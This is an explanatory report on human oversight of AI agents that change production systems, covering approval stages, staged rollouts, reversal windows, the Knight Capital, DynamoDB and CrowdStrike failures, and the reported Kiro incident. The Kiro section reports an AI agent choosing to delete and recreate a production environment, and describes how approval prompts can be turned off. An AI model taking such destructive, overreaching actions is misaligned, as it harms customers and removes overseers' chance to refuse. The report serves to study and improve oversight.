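# Human oversight of AI agents that change production systems on their own

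## How a change reaches production, and where people used to decide

The software behind online services changes all the time. Engineers call the live systems and data that users depend on *production*, as opposed to test copies, and they call putting a change into effect there *deployment*. Deployments can fix faults, but they can also cause them. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, new program versions and new settings trigger most of the company's incidents. Companies therefore check their deployments, and for a long time people did most of the checking. One engineer wrote the change, another approved it, and someone watched what happened after it was deployed.

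Some companies now use AI agents to change production systems. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act and respond to the results. A few of these agents find faults in live systems, choose fixes and deploy them without human approval. Human oversight of such agents is whatever still lets people limit, see, undo and answer for those changes. The agents work within processes that engineers built for one another, so this section starts with an ordinary repair made by people.

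### One repair, from alert to rollback

Suppose a small web shop runs its checkout program under Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that starts programs on a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. A settings file limits the program to 256 mebibytes of memory, but trade has grown and the program now sometimes needs more. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the operating system may kill a program that exceeds its limit, but only when memory runs short, so the program can stay over the limit for a while. When the operating system does kill it, Kubernetes restarts it, and a few customers see their checkout fail.

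When the share of failed requests crosses a threshold, an alarm pages the on-call engineer. People have already decided where to set that threshold. The engineer then decides whether the fault is real, how urgent it is and whom it affects.

Diagnosis takes more judgement. The logs show the program running out of memory, which could have two causes. The limit may be too low for the new traffic, or last week's release may leak memory, in which case a higher limit would only postpone the next crash. The engineer concludes that the limit is too low, decides to double it to 512, and edits the line. The file is in version control, which keeps every earlier version and the name of whoever changed it.

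A colleague then has to approve the change. Under a rule called *separation of duties*, whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, said that its own teams' pipelines (the automated steps that carry a change into production) block any change that a member of the service's team has not reviewed. The reviewer judges whether the change is correct, whether it has enough tests, whether monitoring would detect a failure, and whether the team could do a *rollback* (return the system to an earlier version or state). This is normally the last time a person at AWS approves the change.

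The pipeline then builds the program, tests its parts, and installs it in a series of test environments, the last as close to production as the team can make it. These tests could easily miss a bad memory limit. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, and few test environments reproduce a busy Saturday. The pipeline therefore keeps checking the change on real customers through a *staged rollout*. It releases the change to a small share of machines or users first and widens the release only if measurements stay healthy. This limits the *blast radius*, which is how many services, machines or users a change can harm. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic causes an overall failure rate of 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, instead of the 20% it would cause if everyone got it at once.

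AWS rolls out changes gradually. A new version goes first to "one box", typically a single virtual machine or container that serves at most 10% of a region's requests. The pipeline then installs it on at most a third of the region's machines at a time, and moves from region to region in growing waves. It waits and monitors the new version for at least an hour after the one-box stage, at least half a day after the first wave, and at least two to four hours after each later wave. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. If an alarm goes off during a deployment or the wait that follows, the pipeline reinstalls the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has begun to respond.

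People once made all of these decisions. Clare Liguori, the engineer who wrote AWS's account, recalls an earlier job in which she spent hours rolling out each fix and then searched the logs for damage. At Amazon, no one actively watches most deployments. Her article dates from 2020, so much of the process was automated well before today's agents entered it. The automation follows rules that people set about which alarms count, how long to wait and when a deployment may start. Some of those rules still depend on a person being available. AWS teams avoid automatic deployments at night and on weekends, because an engineer would take longer to respond if a rollback needed help. In the rare cases when an urgent fix requires shorter waits, people get more involved, with very experienced engineers reviewing the change and the team watching it go out. Repairs to a failing system are often this urgent,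 and they are the changes a company would most like an agent to make overnight.

### What an agent needs to do the same work

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop: it plans, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome. A language model by itself only produces output. The software around it, called the *harness*, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval.

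To repair the web shop, an agent needs tools that read logs, measurements and the history of recent deployments, and a tool that edits the settings file or runs commands on the live system. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the tool calls by one Amazon team's agent only read data, which leaves 3.1% that could break something.

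An agent also needs credentials, which prove its identity to the systems it touches. A *permission* is a rule that determines whether a system accepts a kind of action from a given identity. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a product that repairs cloud systems. Its agent has its own identity and no access until someone grants it. The customer chooses between a level that mostly allows viewing and one that allows changes. If the agent lacks a permission, an administrator can lend it theirs for one operation. Approval is separate from permissions. Microsoft offers one mode in which the agent asks before it changes infrastructure and another in which it acts and then reports. An agent with wide permissions and no approval step can immediately do anything those permissions cover.

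Limits on an agent also differ in reliability. In a walkthrough published by AWS, one agent investigates an alarm and a second, the coding agent Kiro, writes the fix. Kiro has instructions to change at most three files, create or delete none, and leave certain protected files alone. A language model may fail to follow instructions, so the more reliable limit comes from ordinary scripts, which check the number of changed files and look for protected ones before the fix goes any further. If the checks pass, the system opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that waits for a reviewer. The only human step left is for a developer to approve it.

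Without it, the arrangement becomes a *closed loop*, in which one automated system detects a fault, diagnoses it, applies a fix and checks the result with no human step. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, divide the loop into eight stages and observe that people traditionally took part in every one, with automation for the mechanical parts. For the web shop, the handover would look like this:

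| Stage | What a person used to decide | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something wrong? | An alarm with a preset threshold |
| Triage | Is it real, how urgent is it, whom does it affect? | The agent groups alerts and estimates the blast radius |
| Diagnose | Is the limit too low, or does the program leak memory? | The agent reads logs and past incidents |
| Plan | Raise the limit, fix the program or just restart it? | The agent picks an action, perhaps from a permitted list |
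| Approve | Should this change go ahead? | A rule based on the risk of the action |
| Remediate | When should it go out, and how fast? | The pipeline, or a direct command |
| Verify | Has the shop recovered? | The agent repeats the check that failed |
| Learn | What should happen next time? | The system stores the episode for later diagnoses |

Small closed loops have long existed, such as Kubernetes restarting a dead program or a pipeline rolling back a change when an alarm fires. Engineers wrote those responses in advance. An agent can pick a response that nobody foresaw, so diagnosis and planning are the stages to worry about. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says models are superb at reading logs but still struggle to tell correlation from cause. An agent makes that mistake if it raises the memory limit on a leaking program, and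 the shop may look healthy until the memory runs out again.

Practitioners disagree about how soon the last human step will disappear. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), the podcaster Darin Pope doubted that agents could, within the next few years, fix problems and ship the fixes with no human involved. His guest, Nawaz Dhandala, would put an agent on call today, but described a setup in which a person still reviews the fix. AWS reports that a team in Amazon's advertising business has begun experimenting with agents that propose and ship fixes on their own.

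### Before, during or after

Under *prior approval*, which engineers often call "human in the loop", a person must agree to a particular change before it takes effect. Refusing a harmful change prevents the harm. This matters most for an *irreversible action*, one whose effects a rollback cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of some data or sending money. But waiting for approval causes delay, and the shop keeps losing orders until someone wakes up. Reviewers can also catch only the problems they can see, and a colleague who sees "256" changed to "512" in a file cannot tell from that edit that there is a leak.

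*Supervision*, or "human on the loop", lets changes take effect without approval while a person watches and can intervene. The person can keep a bad change from spreading if they react faster than it spreads. They have plenty of time when a rollout pauses for 12 hours after its first region, but none when a command deletes a database in seconds. The useful measure is therefore the *reversal window*, the time between a change taking effect and its harm becoming irreversible.

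With *review after the fact*, a person examines a change only after it has taken effect. This cannot prevent the first harm but can prevent a second, because the reviewer may notice that the agent treated a symptom, reverse the fix while that is still possible, and narrow the agent's permissions. In an example from Eshun and colleagues, an agent restarts a stuck task and the only human involvement is a notification that someone reads later. That seems enough for a restart, and their sample policy caps automatic retries at five a day for each pipeline. They would always require a human for production deployments, changes to a database's structure, and anything that touches data deletion.

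Reviewers need an *audit log*, a lasting record of who or what took each action, when, with what authority and with what result. Systems don't always produce a full one by default. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* describes a program's version history with a column for the cause of each change, which stays empty unless a person or a tool fills it in. A reviewer could learn that the checkout program changed but not why. Authority is also harder to establish with an agent, because it may have acted on someone else's permissions. When Microsoft's agent borrows an administrator's access, the result shows the administrator's name.

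### Why some changes are harder to undo

Changes to code are usually easy to reverse because the old version still exists. Kubernetes keeps ten old versions by default and can restore one with a single command. Setting that number to zero disables rollback entirely. Rollback can also fail if the new code has already written data that the old code cannot read. AWS avoids this by deploying such a change in two phases. The first prepares every server to read both the old and new formats, and the second starts writing the new one. If the second phase goes wrong, the team can roll it back and the servers can still read all the data.

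*Configuration* means the settings a program runs with, such as the shop's memory limit. Restoring the old value is often the quickest repair, but it can be riskier than it looks because one setting may control every machine at once. AWS sends settings through a separate pipeline, with the same staged rollout and automatic rollback as code, because a bad setting can do as much damage as bad code.

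*Infrastructure* is the machines, networks and access rules that a service runs on. Many teams keep a written description of it that their tools can use to rebuild lost parts. Rebuilding takes time, the service may be down meanwhile, and anything that existed only on the old machine is gone.

*Data*, such as orders and customer accounts, is the hardest to restore. Lost orders have to be recovered from a backup, because reinstalling an earlier version of the program does not bring them back, and a backup made at midnight lacks everything customers bought this morning. An infrastructure change can also destroy data. A command to rebuild a server can delete the orders stored on it, and the person who approves the command may not realize this.

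Even an easy rollback needs practice. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* lists trying a rollback for the first time during an incident as a common mistake.

### Four questions for every case

- **Who could stop the change?** A person counts only if they had the power to intervene and enough warning to use it before the harm was done. For the shop's memory limit, the author and the reviewer both qualify. In a closed loop, perhaps only a preset rule or a missing permission does.
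- **Who could see it?** Someone may have watched it live, received a notification afterwards, or found it in the audit log a week later. An alarm sees only what its owners chose to measure.
- **How fast could someone undo it?** The answer has to be shorter than the reversal window. For a memory limit that is rarely a problem, and for a deleted table without a copy no speed is enough.
- **Who answered for it?** The shop's version history holds the author's name, and the pull request holds the reviewer's. When an agent makes the same edit alone, the record may show only the agent's identity, and behind it stand whoever granted its permissions, the team that owns the checkout program and the company that sold the agent.

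## Automated changes that outran their operators before AI agents

People sometimes have less time to reverse a change than they need to react to it, and companies ran into this problem well before AI agents began changing production systems. At Knight Capital in 2012, CrowdStrike in 2024 and AWS in 2025, ordinary software following fixed rules did damage faster than skilled staff could stop it. A regulator or the company itself has given a detailed account of each failure, so readers can work out how the time was spent and roughly how much damage each minute did.

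### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, traded millions of shares that no customer had asked for. The main account of that day is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

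The router received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones. An old feature called Power Peg had once done this too, and it stopped sending small orders when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if it had been started.

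In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin on August 1. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order flag that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing in stages probably couldn't have exposed the missed server, because orders for the new program wouldn't arrive until August 1.

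At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions.

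Senior staff saw positions building up when the market opened, in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This rollback made things worse, because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers and incoming orders now activated it there too. Rolling back is usually a sensible first move, since the latest change is often the cause.

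Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, so each minute of delay cost it an average of about $10.2 million, or $170,000 a second. The rate probably rose once the other seven servers were also involved. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data, an amount it lost every 44 seconds at the average 2012 rate. The unwanted positions grew faster than the losses, by about $148 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop tied to the $2 million limit would have triggered within seconds.

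The New York Stock Exchange let most of the trades stand. It found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only where the price was at least 30% away from the day's opening price (Los Angeles Times, *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares*, 2012). Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013). The SEC found in its order that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

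### AWS and the deleted addresses

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the network addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that change constantly, so AWS uses software to update them. On the night of October 19, 2025, that software deleted every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

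One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans for which machines should receive traffic. Another, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, so that the others can carry on if one fails. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied, and then works through a list of entry points. That night two copies raced:

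1. One Enactor started on a plan, passed the check, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry point and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
4. The faster Enactor was by then cleaning up, which meant deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted the old plan that had just gone live, and all the addresses went with it.

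The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. The software that normally repaired DNS records could not repair this one, so people had to do it by hand.

The failure began at 11:48 p.m., and AWS says it engaged its engineers immediately. They identified DNS as the source at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had temporary fixes in place, which also repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the DNS records at 2:25, 157 minutes after the failure began. For most of that night, customers could not open support cases.

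Restoring the addresses did not fix EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 keeps a *lease* on each physical server, a temporary claim it must keep renewing. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable, and EC2 could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14 a.m. EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the deletion.

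Another automatic safeguard caused trouble during the recovery. Health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so the system that spreads traffic across machines took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off that system's automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

### CrowdStrike and the machines that stayed down

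CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of this program, released them in stages, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The settings that told the sensor which behavior to look for went out faster. An automatic checker approved them, and CrowdStrike released them without a staged rollout or any choice for the customer. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) finds the same imbalance across several recent outages: the fastest ways to change a live system usually get less review than code does.

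CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of setting that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the sensor supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they and all the early settings of this type accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to read it. The automatic checker was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 would be there. On July 19, 2024, a new setting required a specific value in the 21st place. The sensor read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

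CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that came online after that were not affected. But Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or about 109,000 for each minute it was available.

Withdrawing the file did not bring those machines back. A crashed computer had to stay online long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed again first. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart on a wired connection because it connects sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. For a virtual machine in the cloud, the instructions were to detach its disk, attach it to another machine, delete the bad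 file and put the disk back. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22.

More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29. Both figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed machines recovered.

CrowdStrike now releases these settings in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. If the faulty file had first gone to 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had withdrawn it before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

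### When a person can still intervene

Chemical engineers plan for this problem using *process safety time*, which the industry body EEMUA defines as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, the plant engineers Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm level and the danger level by the rate of change. One of their compressors has an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, the operator would have ten minutes to respond.

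In those ten minutes the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The same condition holds for changes to production systems, where the action that matters is the reversal:

**time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to reverse < reversal window**

If the left side is larger, a person can watch the change and can explain it later, but cannot prevent its harm. Here is how the three failures compare:

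| | Knight Capital | AWS | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 97 emails over 89 minutes, which nobody acted on; staff saw the positions at the open | Almost immediate | Within the 78 minutes |
| Understand | Staff were still searching while the router traded | 50 minutes | Within the 78 minutes |
| Decide and reverse | No rule for disconnecting; the orders stopped after about 45 minutes | 107 minutes | Withdrawal after 78 minutes, repairs over the following days |
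| Reversal window | 89 minutes from the first email to the open, then almost none for each trade | None for failed connections; for the leases, less than the 157 minutes the repair took | On each machine, until the sensor next used the new setting, probably seconds |

Of the three, only Knight's staff had a realistic chance of preventing all the harm. Until 9:30 they could have fixed the mistake by copying the new code to the eighth server, and 89 minutes was probably enough for that, but they didn't detect the mistake in time. AWS detected its failure at once, but diagnosis alone took 50 minutes, and leases were already running out.

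A late response can still prevent a lot of harm when the harm comes in many small pieces. Knight could not take back its trades, but stopping ten minutes earlier would have saved it about $100 million. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its file likewise protected every computer that had not yet received it.

Akintoye and Harrow also cite industry guidance that an operator should have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. In the three scenarios they simulated, the operator had much less time than that, so they concluded that an alarm would not work as a safety layer. Plants have automatic shutdowns for such cases, and people decide in advance when the plant should stop. Knight's managers had set the $2 million limit in advance, but they relied on someone watching a screen to enforce it.

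### What an AI agent changes

Agents could make detection faster because they can read every message a system produces, including 97 emails that no person opens. *AI in SRE*, by Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a system that collects the context of an alert in about two minutes, before a person sees it. Harm is harder to detect when the agent causes it, because a fix that only treats the symptom also stops the alarm.

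Google reports measured gains from using AI to help engineers understand incidents. Giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, and AI-built investigation dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. If the 44% reduction had applied to the three failures, Knight would have stopped after 25 minutes and still lost about $258 million. AWS would have restored DNS after 88 minutes instead of 157. CrowdStrike would have withdrawn its file after 44 minutes, with about 4.8 million machines already affected. These estimates are generous, because the 44% is an average over incidents the dashboards were built to handle, and these failures were far from routine.

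An agent can also get the cause wrong. Knight's technicians removed the newest code when the oldest code was at fault. Palcuie has observed that models confuse correlation with cause, which suggests that an agent could easily make the same mistake, and make it sooner. The people who take over would then have to untangle the agent's changes as well as the original fault, as Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) predicts.

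Responders may also be out of practice. In his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, warns that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times. InfoQ (2026) suggests regular drills and simulations to keep responders' skills up. Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree, calling it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. They may be right about routine faults, but AWS had no procedure for its lease problem and recovered because engineers who knew the system worked out a remedy during the outage.

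**Deciding** takes almost no time if the agent may act alone. Google's agent already does so for minor incidents and asks a person to approve critical operations. When the agent acts alone, people must instead decide whether to stop it. Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. Knight needed something like this for its router. Like CrowdStrike's withdrawal, though, the button prevents further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones.

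Undoing a bad change may get harder even when the rollback command itself is quick. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that if dozens of other changes follow a bad one, returning to the old version can also remove security fixes made in between. They would rather switch off only the faulty feature or have an agent write a targeted repair. The number of changes is growing. paddo reports that agents trigger more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments at the hosting company Vercel, up from under 3% six months earlier, although this includes previews that are not live releases. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that AI tools that find security flaws add urgent patches to the total, and that some of those patches caused outages in November 2026.

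The **reversal window** can shrink because an agent's mistake can reach more systems than a person's, and reach them faster. Companies can lengthen it again by releasing changes in stages with waits between them, as AWS does. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect these waits to become a bottleneck as agents produce more code, and they want automated checks that can evaluate a release at machine speed. Fast checks can still miss some faults that take time to appear. For example, a ten-minute test won't catch a new version that takes half a day to run out of memory.

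## Amazon's Kiro agent and the 13-hour interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, a service that shows AWS customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, in part of mainland China. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused the interruption. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. Amazon had published a detailed timeline of the October AWS outage, but the only public accounts of this interruption come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters and from Amazon's response. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates it to December 15 but marks the date as approximate.

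### What Kiro did

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 story in the Financial Times. Four sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro carry out certain changes, and that the agent decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of machines, settings and access rules that a program runs in. Rebuilding one from scratch is a reasonable way to repair a test copy, which no customer depends on. In production, customers have no service until the rebuild ends, and this interruption lasted 13 hours.

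TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. In a blog post disputing the story, Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration. It said that only Cost Explorer had failed, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Customers' own machines and databases kept running, so the interruption was small in scope, especially compared with October's outage.

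Neither account covers when staff noticed the problem or how they spent the 13 hours. Deleting an environment usually takes much less time than rebuilding it, so an engineer watching Kiro may have had only moments to stop the deletion once it started. The best chance to prevent the harm was before the command ran, when somebody could still have refused it.

### How two approvals disappeared

The engineer running Kiro or a colleague reviewing its change could have refused the change. The Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. AWS told NIST in 2021 that its pipelines block unreviewed changes, so Kiro's change probably reached production by another route.

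According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. When Kiro sent a command, AWS's access controls therefore checked only whether the engineer using it was allowed to run that command. Amazon told the newspaper that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

When an agent inherits a person's permissions, the company doesn't have to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. If Kiro had needed its own role, someone would have had to consider whether an agent should be able to delete a production environment. Instead it received all the engineer's permissions, including some the engineer may never have used. People can hold a dangerous permission for years without doing harm because they know when not to use it, but an agent looking for a repair may treat it as one more option. RedMonk's *Inside the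 AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) covers context keys, which are labels now available in AWS that separate human from agent actions.

The engineer's own approval should still have been a safeguard, because Amazon says Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. But users can change that default, and Amazon has not said which settings the engineers used in December. Its documentation from June to November 2026 describes several ways to remove the authorization prompt, though any of these may have been added after the incident.

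When Kiro proposes a command, the user can choose "Run and Trust", which also approves similar commands in future. According to Kiro's *Terminal integration*, a user who trusts every command beginning with "npm", a tool for installing software packages, also trusts anything chained after it. For example, `npm install && docker build .` runs without a prompt, even though its second half starts a different program. In a later description, Kiro's *Permissions*, Kiro checks each part of such a line separately.

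Users can also trust every tool at once with a single command. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, Amazon warns against doing this in production and advises anyone who does it elsewhere to use AWS credentials with minimal permissions. The approval prompt and the role's permissions are separate safeguards. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, neither prevented it, because the role allowed it and either Kiro showed no prompt or the engineer approved it.

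Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which the agent works through a task without approval at each step, although a user's rules can still require a prompt for particular actions. The user can interrupt the agent, or press "Revert" to restore the files on their own computer, but this would not bring back a cloud environment. In a newer mode, "Approve for me", a model judges any action that the user's rules do not cover. It approves actions it considers safe, blocks those it considers unsafe, and asks the user when it is unsure.

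Employers can restore some of these prompts. Kiro applies the strictest rule that matches an action, so an employee's settings cannot override an employer's rule that blocks the action or requires a prompt for it. But the prompt still goes to the engineer who gave Kiro the task, whereas separation of duties requires involving a colleague.

### "User error" and agent autonomy

Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person entering commands manually. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

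One way to test these explanations is to assume that Kiro did delete the environment, and then change one condition at a time:

| If this had been different | Likely result | Whose explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The role did not permit the deletion | AWS refuses the command, whether a person or an agent sends it | Amazon's |
| Kiro picked a smaller repair | Cost Explorer stays up, and the role stays too broad | The employees' |
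| The engineer had to approve this command | The engineer can refuse it, if they read it carefully | Both |
| A colleague had to approve this command | The colleague can refuse it, if the request makes clear what Kiro will delete | Both |

Any of these differences could have prevented the interruption, so "user error" and "agent autonomy" can both be causes. The role explains why AWS accepted the deletion, but not where the idea of deleting the environment came from. Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made the same error, but said that in this case no person had. An engineer who types a deletion command has chosen to delete something, while one who hands an agent a problem may first learn of the deletion when the service fails.

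"User error" may also cover mistakes by two people, since an engineer ran Kiro and someone gave that engineer a role with too many permissions. Amazon has not said who set up the role or whether the engineer knew how much it allowed.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its published replies contain no figures that would let outsiders check. Even if the error rate were the same, engineers who make more changes with an agent's help would make more mistakes in total. The employee's claim that the outages were foreseeable is also hard to check. Amazon now warns Kiro's users, on a page dated June 2026, that a request to optimize their cloud machines might shut down running ones, but that warning is too late to show what managers expected in December 2025.

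Amazon and its engineers may both have had reasons to favor their own accounts. GeekWire observes that any account of AI-caused outages is particularly unwelcome to Amazon because it sells these tools to its cloud customers. According to Gizmodo, its engineers would have preferred rival coding tools to Kiro, which the company reportedly encouraged them to use.

Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools, had played a part in another outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that this event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its blog post then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In these statements, which are consistent with one another, Amazon disputes where the event happened but does not say how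 much an AI tool contributed to it.

### Peer review for production access

After the December incident, AWS trained its staff and introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This remedy is reasonably consistent with Amazon's explanation that user error was to blame, since catching such errors is one of the main purposes of peer review. The Decoder finds the safeguards hard to reconcile with that explanation because Amazon added them only after the incident. Requiring peer review also suggests that Amazon saw problems beyond the one misconfigured role. Correcting that role would have prevented this deletion, but a reviewer might also catch a harmful command that a correctly configured role allows.

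The protection the new rule gives depends on what the colleague reviews, which Amazon has not explained. If the colleague approves only an engineer's access to production, an agent using that access can still delete something neither person had in mind. Reviewing each change would let the colleague see a planned deletion before it happens. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production. That restriction would also apply to agents that inherit engineers' permissions.

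A mandatory second approval would also do little if the reviewer did not read the code. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, in which 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

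### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, according to the Financial Times. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that during one incident, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". The Financial Times and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

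CNBC also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, had acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Treadwell also planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

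Amazon responded in a second blog post that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that the outages had nothing to do with AWS, that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

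Part of this dispute comes from the difference between AI-assisted changes and AI-written code. If an engineer writes a change by hand on the advice of an AI tool, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's statement about code therefore does not contradict the internal document. Amazon's count of a single incident is harder to reconcile with a "trend", although the document covered several months and Amazon was describing one week.

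The post also says the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI", because Amazon's systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. That explains why the outage was large, but the AI tool's bad advice still helps explain why the engineer made the error.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers needed two reviews before each deployment. This account and Amazon's denial of new approval rules could both be true if the reviews covered all changes, whether or not AI had helped with them. That explanation doesn't fit the reported rule on senior approval, which specifically concerned AI-assisted changes, but Treadwell may have proposed that rule without the company adopting it.

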